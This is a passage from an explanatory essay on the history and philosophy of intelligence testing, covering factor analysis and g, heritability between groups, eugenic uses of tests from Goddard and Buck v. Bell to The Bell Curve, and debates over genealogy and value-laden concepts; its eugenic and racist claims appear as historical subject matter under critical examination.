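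Researchers cannot observe g directly, so they infer each test's loading from the correlations. Multiplying vocabulary's correlations with number series and shape puzzles, then dividing by the correlation between those two, gives the square of vocabulary's loading. Here that is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The square is also the share of the variation in vocabulary scores that g accounts for. Averaged over the four tests, this share is about 44%, so even in this idealised example g does not account for most of the variation. Methods that summarise many correlations with a few such factors are called factor analysis.

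Real test scores don't fit a single general factor neatly. In 1938 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone explained them with seven "primary mental abilities", such as verbal fluency and spatial visualisation. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) notes that his view is compatible with Spearman's if a general factor sits above the more specific abilities in a hierarchy. The psychologist John Carroll took this approach in 1993.

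### The same pattern without a single cause

A single cause would produce the correlations in the table, but so would other arrangements, as the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. He supposed that the mind consists of many small, unrelated elements and that each test draws on a random sample of them.

Suppose there are 10,000 elements, of which vocabulary uses 6,400 and number series 4,900. By chance, 64% of the number series elements, or 3,136, will also belong to vocabulary. If all the elements matter equally, the correlation between the two tests is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of 6,400 × 4,900. That is 3,136 / 5,600, or 0.56, as in the table. If shape puzzles use 3,600 elements and digit memory 2,500, the other correlations match the table too. A psychologist would extract the same g from these scores, even though the tests only share elements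 and no single ability underlies them.

In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another alternative, the mutualism model, in which abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow. A child with a good memory learns more words, for example, and knowing more words makes it easier to remember what people say. In the simplest case, with two abilities, the final level of each is its own starting potential, which is independent of the other's, plus a fraction of the other's final level. If that fraction is 0.3 and the potentials vary equally, the correlation between the two abilities is 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3²), or about 0.55, which is substantial even though they have no common cause.

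The correlations in the table cannot show which model is right, but the models make different predictions about how abilities change. If g is a single cause, raising it should improve performance on every test. On Thomson's model, training would help only with tests that use the trained elements. On the mutualism model, an early improvement in one ability could spread to others over several years. Choosing between the models therefore requires evidence about how abilities develop and respond to training, which factor analysis of adults' scores from a single day cannot provide.

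### Gould's charge of reification

Gould's broader complaint in *The Mismeasure of Man* was that psychologists had reified intelligence, or mistaken an abstraction for a thing. Jacobin's *Remeasuring Stephen Jay Gould* (2017) summarises the fallacy as reducing intelligence to a single number and then ranking people by it. Spearman did reify g when he came to think of it as a kind of mental energy, and Thomson's model shows that the correlations did not justify this inference.

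*Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (2019) reports that psychologists who work on testing received Gould's book far more coldly than the public did. The educational psychologist Arthur Jensen accused Gould of attacking "a museum collection of scientific fossils" and straw men. Psychologists who work on testing defend g on the grounds that it predicts things that matter, whatever causes it. Pothos and Widdows note that test scores predict how long people live, as well as their success at school and work. Economists use a price index in much the same way. No single force moves all prices, but the index still shows how far a pensioner's money will go.

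This is a good defence of using g for prediction, and Gould's charge does not apply to it. But it does not support claims about what g is. Anyone who says that g is a property of the brain, or that a low score reveals a limit no teaching can overcome, needs evidence about causes. The correlations are equally consistent with mutualism, in which schooling could matter a great deal. Gould went too far if he meant that a statistical factor cannot correspond to anything real, because the correlations are real and something must explain them.

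### Heritability within and between groups

The most contentious claim about what causes differences in intelligence is that they are inherited. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a particular population that comes from genetic differences. It does not measure how far genes produce the trait. Genes build the human hand, for example, but *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence* (2022) points out that much of the variation in finger number comes from accidents with machinery. Heritability also changes with circumstances. *Understanding the effects of education through the lens of biology* (2018) describes research on young children in which the heritability of IQ was higher where their environments varied less.

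Jensen argued in 1969 that the high heritability of IQ pointed to a genetic explanation for racial differences in school achievement. The geneticist Richard Lewontin answered with a thought experiment, retold in *Heritability within groups is uninformative about differences among groups* (Schraiber and Edge, 2024). Two plots of corn are grown from the same genetically varied seed. Conditions are uniform within each plot but much better in one than in the other. All the differences in height within a plot are genetic, so heritability is 100%, but the difference in average height between the plots is entirely environmental.

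The behaviour geneticist John DeFries objected that Lewontin had chosen an extreme case. He derived a formula connecting heritability within groups to heritability between them, and Jensen cited it repeatedly. But the formula also requires the share of total genetic variation that lies between the groups. Nobody can estimate this share without controlling the environment, so using the formula requires already knowing what is in dispute.

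Schraiber and Edge show that Lewontin's point holds generally. Let G be the average difference between two groups that is due to genes, and E the average difference that is due to environment. The gap that a researcher observes is G + E, and heritability between the groups is:

G² / (G + E)²

This expression does not include heritability within the groups. Suppose that one group outscores another by 10 points. If genes and environment each contribute 5 points to that lead, the heritability between the groups is 25 / 100, or 0.25. It is also 0.25 if the higher-scoring group has a genetic disadvantage of 5 points and an environmental advantage of 15. So even someone who knew the heritability between the groups would not know which group genes favoured.

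The argument shows that studies of twins or families within one group, however good, cannot determine whether a gap between groups is environmental. It does not prove that any particular gap is. A plant breeder could find out by growing both kinds of seed in the same soil. Researchers cannot do the equivalent with Black and White Americans, who differ on average in income, schooling and how other people treat them.

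## Ranking races, sexes and disabled people by intelligence test

American psychologists began comparing races before they had intelligence tests, and at first they could interpret almost any result as a sign of White superiority. *Examining Psychology's Contributions to the Belief in Racial Hierarchy* (Faye, Bazar and colleagues, 2021), a historical review commissioned by the American Psychological Association (APA), gives two early examples. In 1895 a researcher reported that White people reacted more slowly than Black and Native American people, and claimed this was because a more evolved mind stops to think. Two years later another found that Black children did better than White children on a memory task, and attributed this to their "primitive brains". Binet's scale made results harder to reinterpret in this way, because everybody agreed that a high score was better than a low one. Psychologists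 who wanted to rank groups soon adopted it, but their opponents could also use it against them.

### Goddard and the "moron"

Henry Goddard, who directed research at a school for the "feeble-minded" in Vineland, New Jersey, brought Binet's scale to the United States. He classified adults with a mental age of eight to twelve as "morons", a word he coined from Greek, and placed "imbeciles" and "idiots" below them. *Inventing The SAT* (Owen, 1984) quotes a 1914 passage in which Goddard opposed letting the "feeble-minded" marry or have children. He also made a version of the right-to-rule claim, writing that "the intelligent group must do the planning and organizing for the mass" (reprinted in New Learning Online's *Goddard on IQ*).

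Whether someone was classed as feeble-minded depended heavily on the grading method. *Social Attitudes* describes a 1917 comparison of nine methods then in use, applied to women inmates at Bedford, a New York reformatory. The share of the women classed as feeble-minded ranged from 34% under one method to 100% under another.

In 1913 Goddard's staff spent two and a half months testing immigrants at Ellis Island. He published the results in 1917, and they became notorious. 79% of the Italians, 80% of the Hungarians, 83% of the Jews and 87% of the Russians had scored as feeble-minded. *Intelligence Tests and the Immigration Act of 1924* (Snyderman and Herrnstein, 1983) points out that later writers often misreport this study. It covered only 178 steerage passengers, and the staff had left out anyone who seemed obviously feeble-minded or obviously normal. Goddard wrote that he was not trying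 to find the percentage of feeble-minded people among immigrants in general. But he also supposed that the true figures for steerage passengers would be only slightly lower, so his critics had grounds for saying that he generalized from the sample.

The groups were small. The Survey's *Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (1917), a magazine summary of the study, reports that one group's 83% was 25 people out of 30. (The magazine calls them Russians, but the numbers match Goddard's Jewish group.) The staff worked mostly through interpreters, and they marked people down for saying that a horse is "to ride on" instead of defining it. Goddard found the results hard to believe. He made an easier scale from the questions that three quarters of the immigrants had passed, and more than 40% of the Jewish group still failed it. He thought the immigrants' poor surroundings were a more likely cause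 than heredity, although he blamed heredity for feeble-mindedness in Americans.

The Survey reported that deportations for feeble-mindedness rose by about 350% in 1913 and 570% in 1914, compared with the previous five years, and partly credited the study. But officials never excluded immigrants at rates close to Goddard's percentages. *US Faces Great Eugenic Problem* (1917) reports that they excluded 1,247 people as mentally defective in 1914, when more than a million immigrants arrived. Two years after the tests, the Vineland school searched for fifty of the immigrants tested. It found two and heard news of three others, and all five were apparently doing well.

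### Sterilisation and *Buck v. Bell*

Eugenicists started sterilising people without intelligence tests. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, according to Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell*, before Goddard had translated Binet's work. The tests later gave officials a quick and apparently scientific way to choose their victims. In 1914 Goddard represented psychology on a committee that recommended segregation and sterilisation and asked psychologists for tests to identify candidates.

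Carrie Buck grew up with foster parents in Charlottesville, Virginia. She progressed normally through five years of school before they took her out to do housework, according to the encyclopedia article *Buck v. Bell*. At seventeen she became pregnant and said that a relative of her foster parents had raped her. A Binet–Simon test gave her a mental age of nine. Her foster parents had her committed to the institution that already held her mother, Emma, whom officials had labelled a "low grade moron". Virginia then chose Buck to test its new sterilisation law in the courts.

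The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Buck v. Bell* by eight votes to one. In the majority opinion, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes (1927) compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination and wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". On Goddard's scale, a mental age of nine made Buck a moron, not an imbecile. The third generation was her baby daughter Vivian, whom a social worker had judged "not quite normal". Vivian later made her school's honour roll, and died at the age of eight.

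Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell* notes that sterilisations increased markedly across the country after the ruling. American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people. Teaching American History puts the total at almost 70,000, about 20,000 of them in California. Virginia repealed its sterilisation law in 1974 and apologised in 2002.

### The Army tests and Brigham's ranking

During the First World War the psychologist Robert Yerkes got permission to test Army recruits. Men who could read English took a written test, the Army Alpha. Most of the others took the Army Beta, which used mazes, number codes and unfinished pictures. Examiners gave the Beta instructions mainly in mime, while orderlies walked around telling the men to "hurry up, quick".

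Gould thought that most of the men who took the Beta must have been confused or terrified. *Stephen Jay Gould’s Analysis of the Army Beta Test* defends the test. No man lost his place in the Army because of a test score alone. On average, only about 5% of men scored zero on a Beta subtest, and Beta scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the Stanford–Binet. These results are a good answer to Gould's claim that the Beta could not have measured intelligence at all. But the 5% figure comes from men who were literate enough to take the Alpha as well, so it is weak evidence about the men the Beta was designed for. The Alpha also had problems, since the most common score on six of its eight subtests was zero.

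A test can be a reasonable rough guide for assigning recruits to jobs and still be useless for ranking nations or races by inborn ability. The average White draftee scored a mental age of about thirteen on the Army tests, so nearly half of White draftees counted as "morons" by Goddard's definition. Yerkes's committee put 89% of Black recruits in the same category. The journalist Walter Lippmann ridiculed the idea that the average adult could have less than average adult intelligence.

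Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had worked on the tests, used them to rank nations and races anyway. In *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), he borrowed the eugenicist Madison Grant's division of Europeans into Nordic, Alpine and Mediterranean races. He ranked them in that order, with Black Americans at the bottom, and recommended admitting only Nordic immigrants.

In Brigham's data, immigrants who had lived in the United States for more than twenty years scored the same as men born there, and more recent arrivals scored lower. The obvious explanation is that people do better on American tests as they get used to American life. Brigham concluded instead that newer immigrants were less intelligent than earlier ones. He argued that if language and schooling explained the pattern, scores would have risen with length of residence on the Alpha test but not on the wordless Beta.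 They rose equally on both. His argument assumes that living in America doesn't help people with mazes, number codes and pictures, an assumption the Army's testers had doubted.

Other psychologists attacked Brigham's book at once. Edwin Boring, who had helped run the Army tests, wrote in 1923 that "the chances are that he is wrong". William Bagley showed that recruits scored higher if they came from states with better schools. The anthropologist Melville Herskovits, in *Brains and the immigrant*, found that immigrants' scores also tended to follow the quality of education in their home countries. Neither correlation proves that schooling caused the differences, but Brigham needed to rule out that explanation and could not.

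Brigham retracted his findings in a 1930 article. He had combined scores from different tests by a method that other researchers had shown to be unsound, and he wrote that his study was "without foundation". Cave describes this as an admission that the whole analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless. Owen's more sceptical reading is more convincing, because Brigham rejected comparisons made "with existing tests", which left open whether a better test might find such differences, and he did not mention Black Americans.

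### Whether the tests shaped the Immigration Act of 1924

The Immigration Act of 1924 set a quota for each country based on the 1890 census, taken before most southern and eastern European immigrants had arrived. Cave writes that Brigham's work contributed to stricter immigration laws. Gould makes the stronger claim that the debates in Congress "continually invoke the army data".

In more than 600 pages of floor debate, Snyderman and Herrnstein found a single exchange about the tests, in which one congressman cited the Army results and another disputed them. No leading tester gave evidence. When a lobbyist praised Brigham's book to a Senate committee, its chairman, LeBaron Colt, replied that the Athenians and Romans had belonged to the supposedly inferior Mediterranean race.

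Winston (2020), in *Scientific Racism and North American Psychology*, thinks the tests mattered more than this. Albert Johnson, the congressman who wrote the Act, knew Brigham's work and was president of the Eugenics Research Association in 1923. The eugenicist Harry Laughlin presented six pages on the Army results to Johnson's committee. Terman boasted in 1924 that congressmen were appealing to psychology for help with immigration policy.

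Some of this evidence is thin. Laughlin's six pages came from a 206-page report, and Terman had reason to exaggerate his field's importance. But a search of the debates would not reveal what Johnson had read or discussed with his friends. Winston also accepts that the Act would almost certainly have passed without any test data. Gould was therefore wrong about the debates, and the tests probably only lent some respectability to a law that Congress already wanted.

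### Testing in schools

Tests did more direct harm in schools, where a score could determine a child's education. In 1916 Terman wrote that low intelligence was very common among Mexican, Native American and Black families, and recommended special classes that would turn their children into "efficient workers". Faye and colleagues describe how schools for Mexican Americans across the Southwest adopted this model. Rethinking Schools' *An Untold Story of Resistance* adds that schools routinely used low IQ scores to place Black children in lower tracks or vocational schools.

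Researchers who compared Black and White pupils often ignored differences between their schools. A 1913 study treated segregated schools as equally good, though South Carolina spent $14.79 on each White pupil that year and $1.68 on each Black pupil.

Some supporters of immigrants also hoped that test scores would help their cause. Palter's *Testing for Race* describes how Stanford researchers tested thousands of Chinese-American and Japanese-American children between 1920 and 1935. White supremacists and pro-immigrant groups both paid for the work.

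### Men's supposed greater variability

Women did about as well as men on the early tests, so people who thought men were intellectually superior needed another argument. According to the variability hypothesis, the sexes have the same average ability but men vary more, so there are more men among both geniuses and the feeble-minded. The psychologist Edward Thorndike used this hypothesis to argue that women had less need of advanced training.

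Mathematically, a small difference in the spread of men's and women's scores can make very high scores about twice as common among men, even if the averages are equal. If both sexes averaged 100 and their scores followed the normal curve, with a standard deviation of 15 for men and 14 for women, about one man in 740 would score above 145, compared with about one woman in 1,530.

In 1914 Leta Hollingworth, a student of Thorndike's, and Helen Montague tested the idea that males vary more than females in everything. They measured 1,000 boys and 1,000 girls at birth, before anyone could have treated them differently. The boys were slightly larger but no more variable. This was evidence against the idea, although a newborn's weight and length are poor guides to its intelligence. Hollingworth also argued that institutions for the feeble-minded held more men because a woman of low ability could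 keep house for her family, whereas a man who could not earn a living soon came to the authorities' attention.

Terman's data did not support the hypothesis either. When he tested about 1,000 Californian children for his 1916 revision, girls scored slightly higher than boys until the age of thirteen, and boys' scores were no more spread out. He suggested that women might have lacked opportunity, which would explain why few became eminent. He later balanced the questions between the sexes, so equal averages on subsequent versions are not evidence about sex differences.

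The hypothesis that males vary more in intelligence than females has since gained some support. In 1932 nearly every eleven-year-old at school in Scotland took the same intelligence test. Boys and girls had almost identical averages, but the boys' scores were slightly more spread out, and many later studies have found the same. This difference is not necessarily inborn, and it is much too small to explain why universities and academies had admitted almost no women.

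### Tests in the British Empire

In South Africa, the psychologist Laurence Fick gave intelligence tests, including the Army Beta, to White, Black, Indian and mixed-race schoolchildren. He concluded in *The Educability of the South African Native* (1939) that Black children had less innate capacity to benefit from schooling. His conclusion suited a government that spent very little on their schooling. Simon Biesheuvel, another South African psychologist, replied in *African Intelligence* (1943) that the children's food, homes and schools differed too much for any test to compare their innate abilities.

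In *Ruling Minds* (2016), the historian Erik Linstrum argues that Fick was not typical of psychologists in the British Empire, whose research often undermined claims of racial superiority. In 1898, for example, Cambridge researchers tested the sight, hearing and other senses of Torres Strait islanders and found them much like those of Europeans. This contradicted a common Victorian belief that "savages" had keen senses at the expense of higher thought. Later testers found that individuals within a colonised population differed widely, which made it harder to justify treating the whole population as inferior. Officials could still use the tests to select clerks and soldiers, so even psychologists who rejected racial theory could be useful to the empire.

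### Turning the tests against racial theory

Black scholars in the United States were among the first to use the tests in this way. Horace Mann Bond, then a young educator at Langston University, reviewed Brigham's book in 1924. Facing History & Ourselves' *Challenging Racist Assumptions* reprints a passage in which he complained that test results had become "funds for propaganda" and urged Black students to master every detail of how the tests worked. In 1927, he reported high scores among Black children from professional families in Chicago.

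Martin Jenkins, a Black psychologist, studied high-scoring Black children in the same city in the 1930s. Some White psychologists attributed such scores to White ancestry. Jenkins and his colleague Paul Witty asked about the family backgrounds of 63 Black children with IQs of at least 125, including a girl who scored 200, and found no more White ancestry than among Black Americans generally. Family reports of ancestry are imprecise, but if the theory were right, they should have shown a large difference.

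Otto Klineberg used the Army's own data to show that Black recruits from Pennsylvania, New York, Illinois and Ohio had scored slightly higher than White recruits from Mississippi, Kentucky, Arkansas and Georgia. He had chosen extreme cases, and within each region White recruits still scored higher on average, but the comparison showed that differences between states could outweigh the difference between races. To test whether the most intelligent Black southerners had moved north, Klineberg examined school records from southern cities and found that the children who left had not been exceptional pupils. He also found that Black children in New York tended to score higher the longer they had lived there.

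White psychologists could easily overlook much of the early criticism by Black scholars. Winston notes that it tended to appear in *The Crisis* and the *Journal of Negro Education*, which editors of mainstream psychology journals did not have to read. In a 1934 survey, 25% of psychologists thought the data showed that Black people were inherently inferior, compared with 5% of sociologists and anthropologists.

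Tests also helped some children whom teachers had overlooked. Godfrey Thomson, whose alternative to *g* required no single general ability, designed tests in the early 1920s to find able pupils in remote Northumberland schools that rarely sent anyone to secondary school. Brigham created the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), which American universities used to select students. Cave writes that he meant it to keep the Ivy League predominantly White, but according to History News Network, it became a way into universities for the immigrants and minorities he had hoped to exclude.

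The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano provided better evidence in 2016 by studying a large Florida school district that had relied on parents and teachers to nominate children for gifted classes. When the district began screening every child with a test, without lowering its standards, many more poor, Black and Hispanic children qualified, because parents and teachers had been overlooking them.

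### *Larry P. v. Riles*

After the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, some psychologists used test scores to defend it. Henry Garrett, a former president of the APA, testified for segregation in court and distributed pamphlets to teachers. In 1968 the newly formed Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on testing. An APA committee acknowledged problems but blamed the misuse of tests rather than the tests themselves.

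In *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), Judge Robert Peckham barred California from using IQ tests to place Black children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded". These classes taught little academic material, and few children ever left them. Black children made up about 10% of the state's pupils but 25% of those in the classes. Peckham found that the state had relied on IQ tests without showing that they were valid for placing Black children there.

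A year later a federal judge in Illinois, John Grady, reached the opposite conclusion in a similar case, *PASE v. Hannon*. He read every question on the tests and decided that only a handful were biased. Reading the questions is a poor way to detect bias, since a question can look fair and still be harder for one group. But showing that the questions were fair would not have resolved Peckham's main concern, which was whether a low score justified putting a child in a class that offered so little.

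### *The Bell Curve* and the present state of the evidence

Richard Herrnstein, who had studied the 1924 Act with Snyderman, published *The Bell Curve* with the political scientist Charles Murray in 1994. *Two Views of The Bell Curve* sympathetically summarises the book's thesis that people and groups differ substantially in intelligence, and that these differences shape modern society and "defy easy remediation". Most of the evidence came from a survey of about 12,000 young Americans who had taken a military aptitude test. Among White Americans, a low score predicted poverty better than having poor parents did. Critics replied that the test partly measured schooling, and that the book's measure of family background was too crude for a fair comparison.

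Herrnstein and Murray also thought it very likely that both genes and environment contributed to the difference in average scores between Black and White Americans, but they did not estimate how much. Cave treats the controversy over their book as a resurgence of the old ideology. The book does resemble Brigham's work, particularly where Herrnstein and Murray worry that less intelligent women were having more children. But they did not claim that intelligent people are entitled to rule. They warned that a "cognitive elite" was separating itself from everyone else and might end up managing the poor as wards of the state.

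In 1996, an American Psychological Association task force led by the psychologist Ulric Neisser reviewed the evidence. It put the gap between the Black and White averages at about 15 points, and concluded that simple bias in the tests did not explain it, because scores predicted achievement about as well for both groups. It found little direct evidence for a genetic explanation, and said that nobody knew the cause. One of the few direct studies of a genetic explanation compared the children German women had with Black and White American soldiers after the Second World War. The children of Black soldiers had an average IQ of about 96.5, and the children of White soldiers about 97. But the Army had rejected more Black than White recruits for low test scores, so the fathers may not have been typical.

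William Dickens and James Flynn estimated in 2006 that Black Americans had gained four to seven IQ points on White Americans since 1972, although Arthur Jensen and Philippe Rushton disputed the figures. Most researchers who have reviewed the subject since then accept that the gap in scores exists, and regard the case for a genetic cause as unproven or weak. Geneticists can now add up the DNA variants a person carries that are associated with schooling or test scores, but this has not settled whether the gap has a genetic cause. They identified most of these variants in people of European descent, and the totals predict schooling and test scores much less accurately for everyone else, so comparing the average totals of two racial groups reveals little about either group.

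## When the history of a concept counts against using it

Goddard, Terman and Brigham used the concept of intelligence to defend policies that few people would defend today. This does not by itself show that anything people now say about intelligence is false. Assuming that it does would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, traces the term to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, who coined it in 1934. She illustrates the temptation to reason this way with the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who remarked that if horses could paint, they would paint their gods as horses. He was suggesting that the Greeks believed in human-looking gods only because they were human themselves. Even if he was right about why they held the belief, it could still be true.

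In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew a related distinction between how someone arrives at a theory and whether the evidence supports it. He had lost his post in Berlin in 1933 and was writing in Istanbul. According to Srinivasan, he seems to have wanted to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories, including his own, for their "Jewish origin". A rule that let critics of intelligence research dismiss a finding because a eugenicist made it would also have let the Nazis dismiss Reichenbach's theories because of their origin.

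But origins sometimes matter. Suppose a man believes a bridge is closed because his neighbour told him so, then learns that the neighbour made it up. The bridge may still be closed, but he no longer has any reason to think it is.

### Beliefs formed without regard to the truth

Srinivasan uses "alethic indifference" for cases like the neighbour's, in which nobody has independent grounds for thinking that the process behind a belief tends to produce true beliefs. Early psychologists' belief in White superiority is a good example. The researcher who in 1895 attributed White people's slower reactions to a more evolved mind could as easily have explained faster reactions the same way. His findings did not support his belief in White superiority if he would have kept it whatever he found.

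Some philosophers draw a much broader conclusion, that most people's moral beliefs are not knowledge even if they are true. They hold that a person knows something only if her way of forming beliefs could not easily have led her astray, and most people would have had different moral beliefs if they had grown up elsewhere. Srinivasan raises two objections. First, a feminist can reply that she relies on reflection about women's experiences rather than on what her teachers told her, and her critic cannot dismiss this reply without assuming that her beliefs are mistaken. Second, the argument undermines itself, because philosophers are more likely to accept its account of knowledge if they trained recently at Oxford.

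These objections are persuasive when the two sides share no way of settling their dispute. They are a weak defense of the 1895 study and of Brigham's explanation of why recent immigrants scored lower, because anyone can see what is wrong with the reasoning in both without first taking a view about race.

A belief with a bad origin can also gain good evidence later. Terman's enthusiasm for testing owed a lot to his belief in eugenics, but many researchers who rejected his politics have since confirmed that test scores predict school results. The history therefore counts much more against claims about the inborn ability of races, which relied on reasoning like Brigham's, than against claims about what the tests predict.

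### What a concept is for

Srinivasan argues that many critics who write histories of concepts, including Nietzsche, Foucault and the feminist legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, mainly ask what a concept does and whose power it protects, rather than whether anyone's beliefs are true. Her example is the historian Samuel Moyn, who argues that talk of human rights has helped powerful states to justify intervening abroad while inequality grew. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that one might as well blame justice or love for not having done enough. Srinivasan answers that Moyn is explaining why a way of talking became so successful, not blaming an ideal, and that part of his explanation is that it was useful to people with power.

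An explanation like Moyn's needs evidence about the present, because people may keep using a concept long after its original purpose has gone. For intelligence, that evidence is mixed. Getting rid of intelligence tests would have helped the Black children whom California placed in special classes, but harmed the poor and Black children in Florida whom schools recognized as gifted only because of a test. Critics who argue this way therefore have to judge each practice separately.

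History can also support a concept. *On possibilising genealogy* (Lorenzini, 2022) describes the usual division between vindicatory genealogies, which support the thing they explain, and unmasking ones, which discredit it. It adds a third, "possibilising" kind, which recovers how people once resisted a form of power that still exists, so that others can see resistance as possible. The story of Horace Mann Bond, who urged Black students to learn exactly how intelligence tests worked, could serve that purpose.

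The philosopher Matthieu Queloz defends pragmatic genealogy, a method that often vindicates the ideas it examines. *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (Queloz, 2024), a summary of his book, describes the method as telling idealised but historically informed stories about what might have driven people to adopt an idea. *Purity and Practical Reason* (Smyth, 2023) names Edward Craig as one of the method's main practitioners. Craig imagined a simple community whose members need to distinguish good informants from bad ones, and suggested that the concept of knowledge met this need.

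One can tell a similar story about intelligence. People who hunt, trade or settle quarrels together need to know who learns quickly and who will cope when a plan goes wrong. This would explain, without any reference to a ruling class, why so many societies have words for a quick mind or good judgement. But it doesn't explain why anyone would need a single scale. A crew choosing a navigator doesn't need to know whether she is also good with words, whether she was born with her talent, or how her nation compares with others. So the story supports ordinary praise for clever people much better than it supports Galton's project. The story is also made up, so it cannot replace evidence about how the concept developed.

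In a 2000 paper on gender and race, the American philosopher Sally Haslanger asked what purposes these concepts should serve, and proposed definitions that would help fight injustice. Her approach might give different answers for different users of the concept of intelligence. A school that wants to know which children need help with reading should test their reading. A doctor studying lead poisoning may prefer a broad score, because lead could harm many abilities at once.

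### Whether anyone can remove the evaluation from a word

A word can keep conveying approval or contempt after people have abandoned the beliefs behind it. Whether speakers can remove that approval or contempt depends on how thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate, combine the two. Philosophers have argued about this for decades.

John McDowell argued that the descriptive and evaluative aspects of a thick concept cannot be separated. His argument implies that an outsider who sees no point in disapproving of sexual display could not reliably apply the word "lewd" to new cases, even with a purely factual description of the acts that people have called lewd so far, because he would not understand the attitude that makes people group those acts together. Bernard Williams also thought that the two aspects were inseparable, and added that people who question their society's thick concepts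 may lose them.

Simon Blackburn replied that critics need to separate a concept's description from its evaluation. Some men call adult women "cute", and Blackburn took them to be admiring an infantile, unthreatening manner. To object, a critic must be able to identify that manner and deny that it deserves admiration. Väyrynen points out that McDowell's side can accept something close to this, since even a concept whose description and evaluation are inseparable may imply a rough description, such as having to do with looking infantile.

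Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka offered a compromise. On their analysis, a courageous act is good because the agent accepts a risk of harm for the sake of something worth more. Description and praise are distinct parts of the word's meaning, but nobody can apply the word without a view about which goals are worth the risk. "Intelligent" seems to work similarly. We use it to praise people for mental abilities that help them do worthwhile things, so people who disagree about what is worthwhile will disagree about who is intelligent. Sepúlveda made this kind of judgement when he compared Mexican craftsmen to spiders.

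In his 2013 book *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty*, Väyrynen goes further and denies that the evaluation is part of the word's meaning. On his view, listeners infer the disapproval because they know that people who say "lewd" usually disapprove of sexual display. He notes that people who don't disapprove avoid even asking "Is the show lewd?" A question asserts nothing, so they should have no trouble asking if the disapproval were simply part of what "The show is lewd" asserts. He also thinks a speaker can sensibly complain that a carnival wasn't lewd and hope that next year's will be.

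In his review of the book, Bedke (2014) mostly accepts the evidence about questions but is less sure about the carnival example. He observes that "He had a drink, but I don't mean an alcoholic one" sounds fine, whereas "The show is lewd, but I don't mean that it's bad in any way" does not. This suggests to him that disapproval is attached to "lewd" by convention, as contempt is to an ethnic insult.

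Sentences of the same kind suggest that "intelligent" carries some praise, since it is odd to say "She is intelligent, but I don't mean that's good in any way." But it is not odd to say "She is the most intelligent person here, but that gives her no right to decide for the rest of us." Jefferson made nearly the same remark about Newton. So a right to rule is probably not part of what "intelligent" means, despite Cave's remark in *Aeon*. People may still associate intelligence with authority, but testing that would take psychological experiments rather than an analysis of the word's meaning.

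### Findings that rest on a value judgement

Even mild praise makes a concept difficult to use in science, because researchers must decide which abilities deserve the praise before they can measure them. The philosopher Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls the resulting findings mixed claims, meaning empirical claims about a cause or a statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. One of her examples is that long commutes go with lower well-being. To test this, a psychologist must first decide whether well-being means pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life or functioning well. "Schooling raises intelligence" is also a mixed claim, and its truth depends partly on whether a large vocabulary counts as intelligence or only as knowledge.

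Nagel, who had helped to name the genetic fallacy, hoped to keep such judgements out of science. Alexandrova thinks the natural way to do this is to state findings as conditionals, such as "if well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes lower it". A researcher can assert this without believing that well-being is life satisfaction. She objects that somebody still has to choose the definition, and that researchers keep facing similar choices during a study, such as which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. She also thinks that handing these choices to philosophers or officials would waste what scientists have learned. Developmental psychologists, for example, came to see attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what institutions did to orphans.

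Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, replies that nothing has to be wasted, because philosophers and officials who did their job properly would listen to the psychologists. He adds that a researcher might choose a definition only because nobody has studied it yet, which involves no view about what is good for people. He is right that rewriting a claim as a conditional doesn't destroy knowledge. But a conditional only protects readers who remember the "if", and a newspaper headline will probably leave it out.

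The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2004 that values need not corrupt research, using studies of divorce as her example. Researchers who think of divorce only as a loss tend to look for damage. If they think it may be a chance for personal growth as well, they will also ask how people are coping years later, and may find harm, benefit or both. Their values affect which questions they ask but don't determine the answers. In a passage that Alexandrova quotes, Anderson requires that a study leave "a fair possibility that evidence will disconfirm" its hypothesis.

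Her standard separates good from bad work in the history of intelligence better than the researchers' politics would. The 1895 study of reaction times fails it. Leta Hollingworth had strong views about women's opportunities, but her study of newborns passes because her measurements could have shown that boys varied more than girls.

### Three concepts with eugenic pasts

Eugenicists developed or promoted many concepts. Later researchers abandoned "feeble-mindedness", kept correlation and regression, and still argue about intelligence.

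Britain's Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 defined feeble-minded people as those who needed "care, supervision, and control" because of a mental defect present from an early age. The definition thus included the judgement that someone else should be in charge of them. The descriptive part was so loose that, at Bedford reformatory, either a third of the women or all of them counted as feeble-minded, depending on the grading method. Without the judgement that these women needed controlling, the label meant very little, and researchers lost almost nothing by giving it up.

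Some people do need help with daily life, and doctors now diagnose intellectual disability by looking at everyday skills as well as test scores. This newer category also depends on human choices. In 1973 the main American professional body in the field lowered its IQ cutoff from about 85 to about 70. On a normal curve, this cut the share of people whose scores could qualify them from about 16% to about 2%, although nobody's abilities had changed.

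Galton developed regression and correlation while studying heredity. In 1886 he published a comparison of the heights of 928 adult children with those of their parents. When the parents' combined height was 3 inches above average, their children were typically only about 2 inches above average. He called this "regression towards mediocrity". It also works in the other direction, since unusually tall people tend to have parents who are closer to average, so it isn't a decline from one generation to the next. It happens whenever two measurements are imperfectly related.

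Karl Pearson, another committed eugenicist, gave correlation its standard formula in 1896. For each person, a researcher works out how many standard deviations each of two measurements lies above or below its average, and multiplies these two numbers together. The correlation, r, is the average of the products:

r = average of (z₁ × z₂)

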